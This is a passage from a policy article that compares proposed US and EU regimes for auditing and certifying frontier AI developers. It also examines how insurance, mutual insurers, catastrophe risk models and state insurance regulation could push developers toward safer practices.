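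The legislation summary site PolicyRisk gives the July thresholds for a very large developer as $5bn in revenue and $10bn in AI spending. Verifiers would have to show technical skill and independence from the AI industry, and could lose their licenses for material misrepresentation. Independent auditors would check each year whether smaller developers above a lower threshold follow their own frameworks, according to BillTrack50, another summary site. The maximum penalty was $1m per violation per day.

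Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call her version the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, two verifiers could judge acceptable risk differently, and a developer that can choose its verifier has a reason to prefer the more lenient one.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, also uses private verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced AI model. Requiring prior approval makes the bill closer to Florida's system. However, the approval would cover the AI system itself, whereas Florida approves the model used to estimate losses.

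The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The evaluators could see a great deal, but those who work inside one company for years may come to share its assumptions. Rotating them between companies would reduce this risk and let them compare methods.

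Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of SAFE AI on November 19. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy, its only Republican backer, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes". Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. If SAFE AI became law in mid-2027, most of it would take effect around the end of 2028.

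### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated a weaker proposal among lawmakers, which Politico published on October 16. It would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices, but the evaluators could certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

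To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

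One argument for involving a court is that if officials can stop a product worth billions of dollars, its developer needs protection from a mistaken or politically motivated order. But a court could provide that protection by reviewing an emergency order soon after officials issue it, instead of deciding beforehand. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic has promised to revise the language that would override some state laws.

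### Europe and the states

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to bringing the risk model itself under review. Developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to model each systemic risk, estimate it in numbers or words, compare the estimate with criteria set in advance, and send a report to the European Commission's AI Office.

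Signatories also agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models, with exceptions if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. From August 2, 2026, the Act lets the Commission enforce the underlying duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The AI Office can therefore challenge a risk estimate, somewhat as the British PRA can challenge an insurer's internal model. But it does not approve the risk model, and a developer does not need that approval to sell its system.

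American states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require an outside audit. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. The developer of a certified system could have used the certificate as a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year.

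SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, whether or not the review made their systems safer. If a certificate cost $5m and saved a developer $100m in expected damages, the developer would come out $95m ahead. A weak certificate could even increase harm by removing the threat of lawsuits without putting an effective check in its place.

| Measure | Who checks | What they check | Position in early December 2026 |
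|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Auditors hired by developers | The company's controls | Voluntary, with first deadlines on December 31 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The company's framework, governance and safeguards | Revised bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers, with government approval | The AI system | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | The AI system | Discussion draft |
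| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without licenses | AI systems and the company's practices | Under revision |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | Tests and controls, plus the developer's own risk estimate | Voluntary code backed by binding law |
| SB 813, as introduced | Private bodies designated by the state | The AI system | Did not become law in 2025 |

### When insurance reduces harm

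Insurers have a more direct use for a risk model, because they need to estimate losses to set a price. But insurance can make a company less careful, since the insurer will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. In a 2025 article, Trout examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, and calls this outcome a net regulatory effect.

How large this effect could be depends on why companies are careless. A company may be unable to pay for the worst accident it could cause, expect a government bailout, cut corners to keep up with rivals, or be overconfident. Trout argues that insurance can help most where an accident would be catastrophic and would harm people other than the company's customers. When a faulty product harms customers, they tend to punish the company themselves, which leaves less for an insurer to correct.

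An insurer with an accurate risk model can correct for a developer's overconfidence. Suppose a developer has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $20bn accident, and a safeguard costing $10m a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce expected losses by $20m a year, but a developer that believes the danger is a tenth of its true size will value it at only $2m and won't buy it. An insurer liable for the whole loss, with an accurate model, could offer a $20m discount for the safeguard, and the developer would then buy it. An insurer as optimistic as the developer would offer only $2m, which is too little to change the developer's decision.

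Insurance is less effective at encouraging safeguards against accidents that a company could never pay for. Suppose the accident would cost $500bn, the developer has $50bn, and a safeguard costing $300m a year would again halve a 0.2% yearly chance. The safeguard would cut society's expected losses by $500m a year, but the developer's by only $50m. If the developer bought $20bn of insurance, the insurer's expected losses would fall by another $20m, but the combined $70m would still be far less than the safeguard's cost. Insurance would have to cover $250bn, on top of the developer's own $50bn, to justify that cost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* put the limit of private cover in the low tens of billions.

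Competition can also limit how much insurers reduce risk. An insurer can inspect customers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them, but it may then lose business to a less strict competitor. Trout therefore recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. The law would bar developers from relying solely on their own subsidiaries for this insurance.

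A mutual would give developers a reason to watch one another. If five developers shared losses equally and one caused a $10bn loss, the other four would pay $8bn of it, so they would want to know whether that developer's risk estimates were sound. But all five would benefit from a model that kept premiums low, so an outside certifier would still have to check the model.

### Exclusions and missing data

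For now, many insurers are trying to avoid AI losses rather than measure them. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI losses from policies. It cites an investigation by The Information, which found that state regulators had by April approved over 80% of such requests by subsidiaries of large insurers. Excluding AI losses costs much less than building a risk model, and insurers can do it without knowing how large the losses might be.

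CSIS applies the Berliner criteria, a nine-part test of whether insurers can cover a risk, and finds that generative AI fails three outright. Insurers do not know the largest possible loss or how often losses will occur, and they cannot see which AI systems policyholders use or how well policyholders control those systems. Uncertainty about the largest loss is worse when many policyholders use the same AI system. If a fault in that system caused 2,000 of them to claim $25m each, insurers would owe $50bn.

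Some specialist insurers sell AI cover. CFC added it to seven types of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool it evaluated itself. CSIS puts the highest coverage limits at $25m to $50m per customer. An insurer with $50m at stake has reason to check whether a chatbot gives customers false information, but not to pay for a detailed model of a catastrophe with losses a thousand times larger.

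Insurance standards are developing along similar lines. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a standard called AIUC-1 for AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Desai reports that the underwriting company and the American accountants' professional body now offer AIUC-1 certification together with an established audit of a business's data controls, and that testers repeat the technical tests every quarter. Quarterly testing suits fast-changing software better than a two-year approval would, but the certificate covers an agent and its controls, not an estimate of losses.

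CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organizations and speed up work on standards for them to apply. It argues that a verifier could tell an insurer whether a customer's safeguards exist. The history of cyber insurance supports the case for government involvement. That market took about 20 years to mature, and by CSIS's account it never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Fire insurers did better, but they had many fires to learn from. In 1896 they founded an association whose safety codes local governments still adopt.

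To supply the missing data, CSIS also proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on one for aviation, which would help first with frequent harms. For the largest losses, it wants Congress to prepare a government backstop like the one for nuclear accidents. Trout's analysis suggests that a developer that expects public money to pay for a catastrophe has less reason to prevent one. Charging developers for the backstop according to their risk would reduce this problem, but the government would then need a risk model it could trust.

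### The NAIC and outside models

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators coordinate their rules, has mostly dealt with insurers' own use of AI. Its model bulletin of December 2023 sets expectations for governance, testing and bias in insurers' systems. As CSIS notes, the bulletin does not address the AI systems that other industries use and that insurers are declining to cover.

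The NAIC's work on third-party models could eventually matter more. In 2024 it set up a task force on data and models that insurers buy from outside firms, and regulators have since drafted a framework under which those firms would register with the states. Regulators could then question a vendor directly instead of relying on an insurer that may not understand what it has bought. The framework is meant to protect customers from unfair prices and decisions, and registering a vendor would not mean accepting its model. But if insurers began using purchased AI risk models to set prices, regulators could use the framework to examine those models.

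### What could make developers or insurers need a certificate

The most obvious way a state could copy Florida's system is to require insurers to base their prices for AI cover on an accepted risk model. This would work poorly at present, because American states regulate the prices of specialist business cover much less tightly than those of home insurance. Many insurers of unusual risks sell through the surplus lines market, where prices generally do not need approval.

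Trout's mandate would create a stronger link, because developers would need insurance to operate and the law could require insurers to price it with a certified model. A licensing law like MONITOR could do something similar without insurance, by requiring every application for release to include a risk estimate from a certified model. Either would make an error in a certified model more serious than it is in Florida, where insurers can switch to another accepted model. If only one AI risk model were certified, an error in it could keep a safe system off the market or let a dangerous one through.

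Capital rules would be a more modest start and would not need an act of Congress. The NAIC's capital formula already requires insurers to hold capital against their 1-in-100-year hurricane and earthquake losses, which they calculate with catastrophe models that regulators allow. State regulators could add a capital charge for a widespread AI failure and reduce it for insurers that use a certified model. Insurers with large AI exposures would then have a reason to demand certified models from modeling firms. But an insurer could avoid the charge by excluding AI losses from its policies, as many are already preparing to do.
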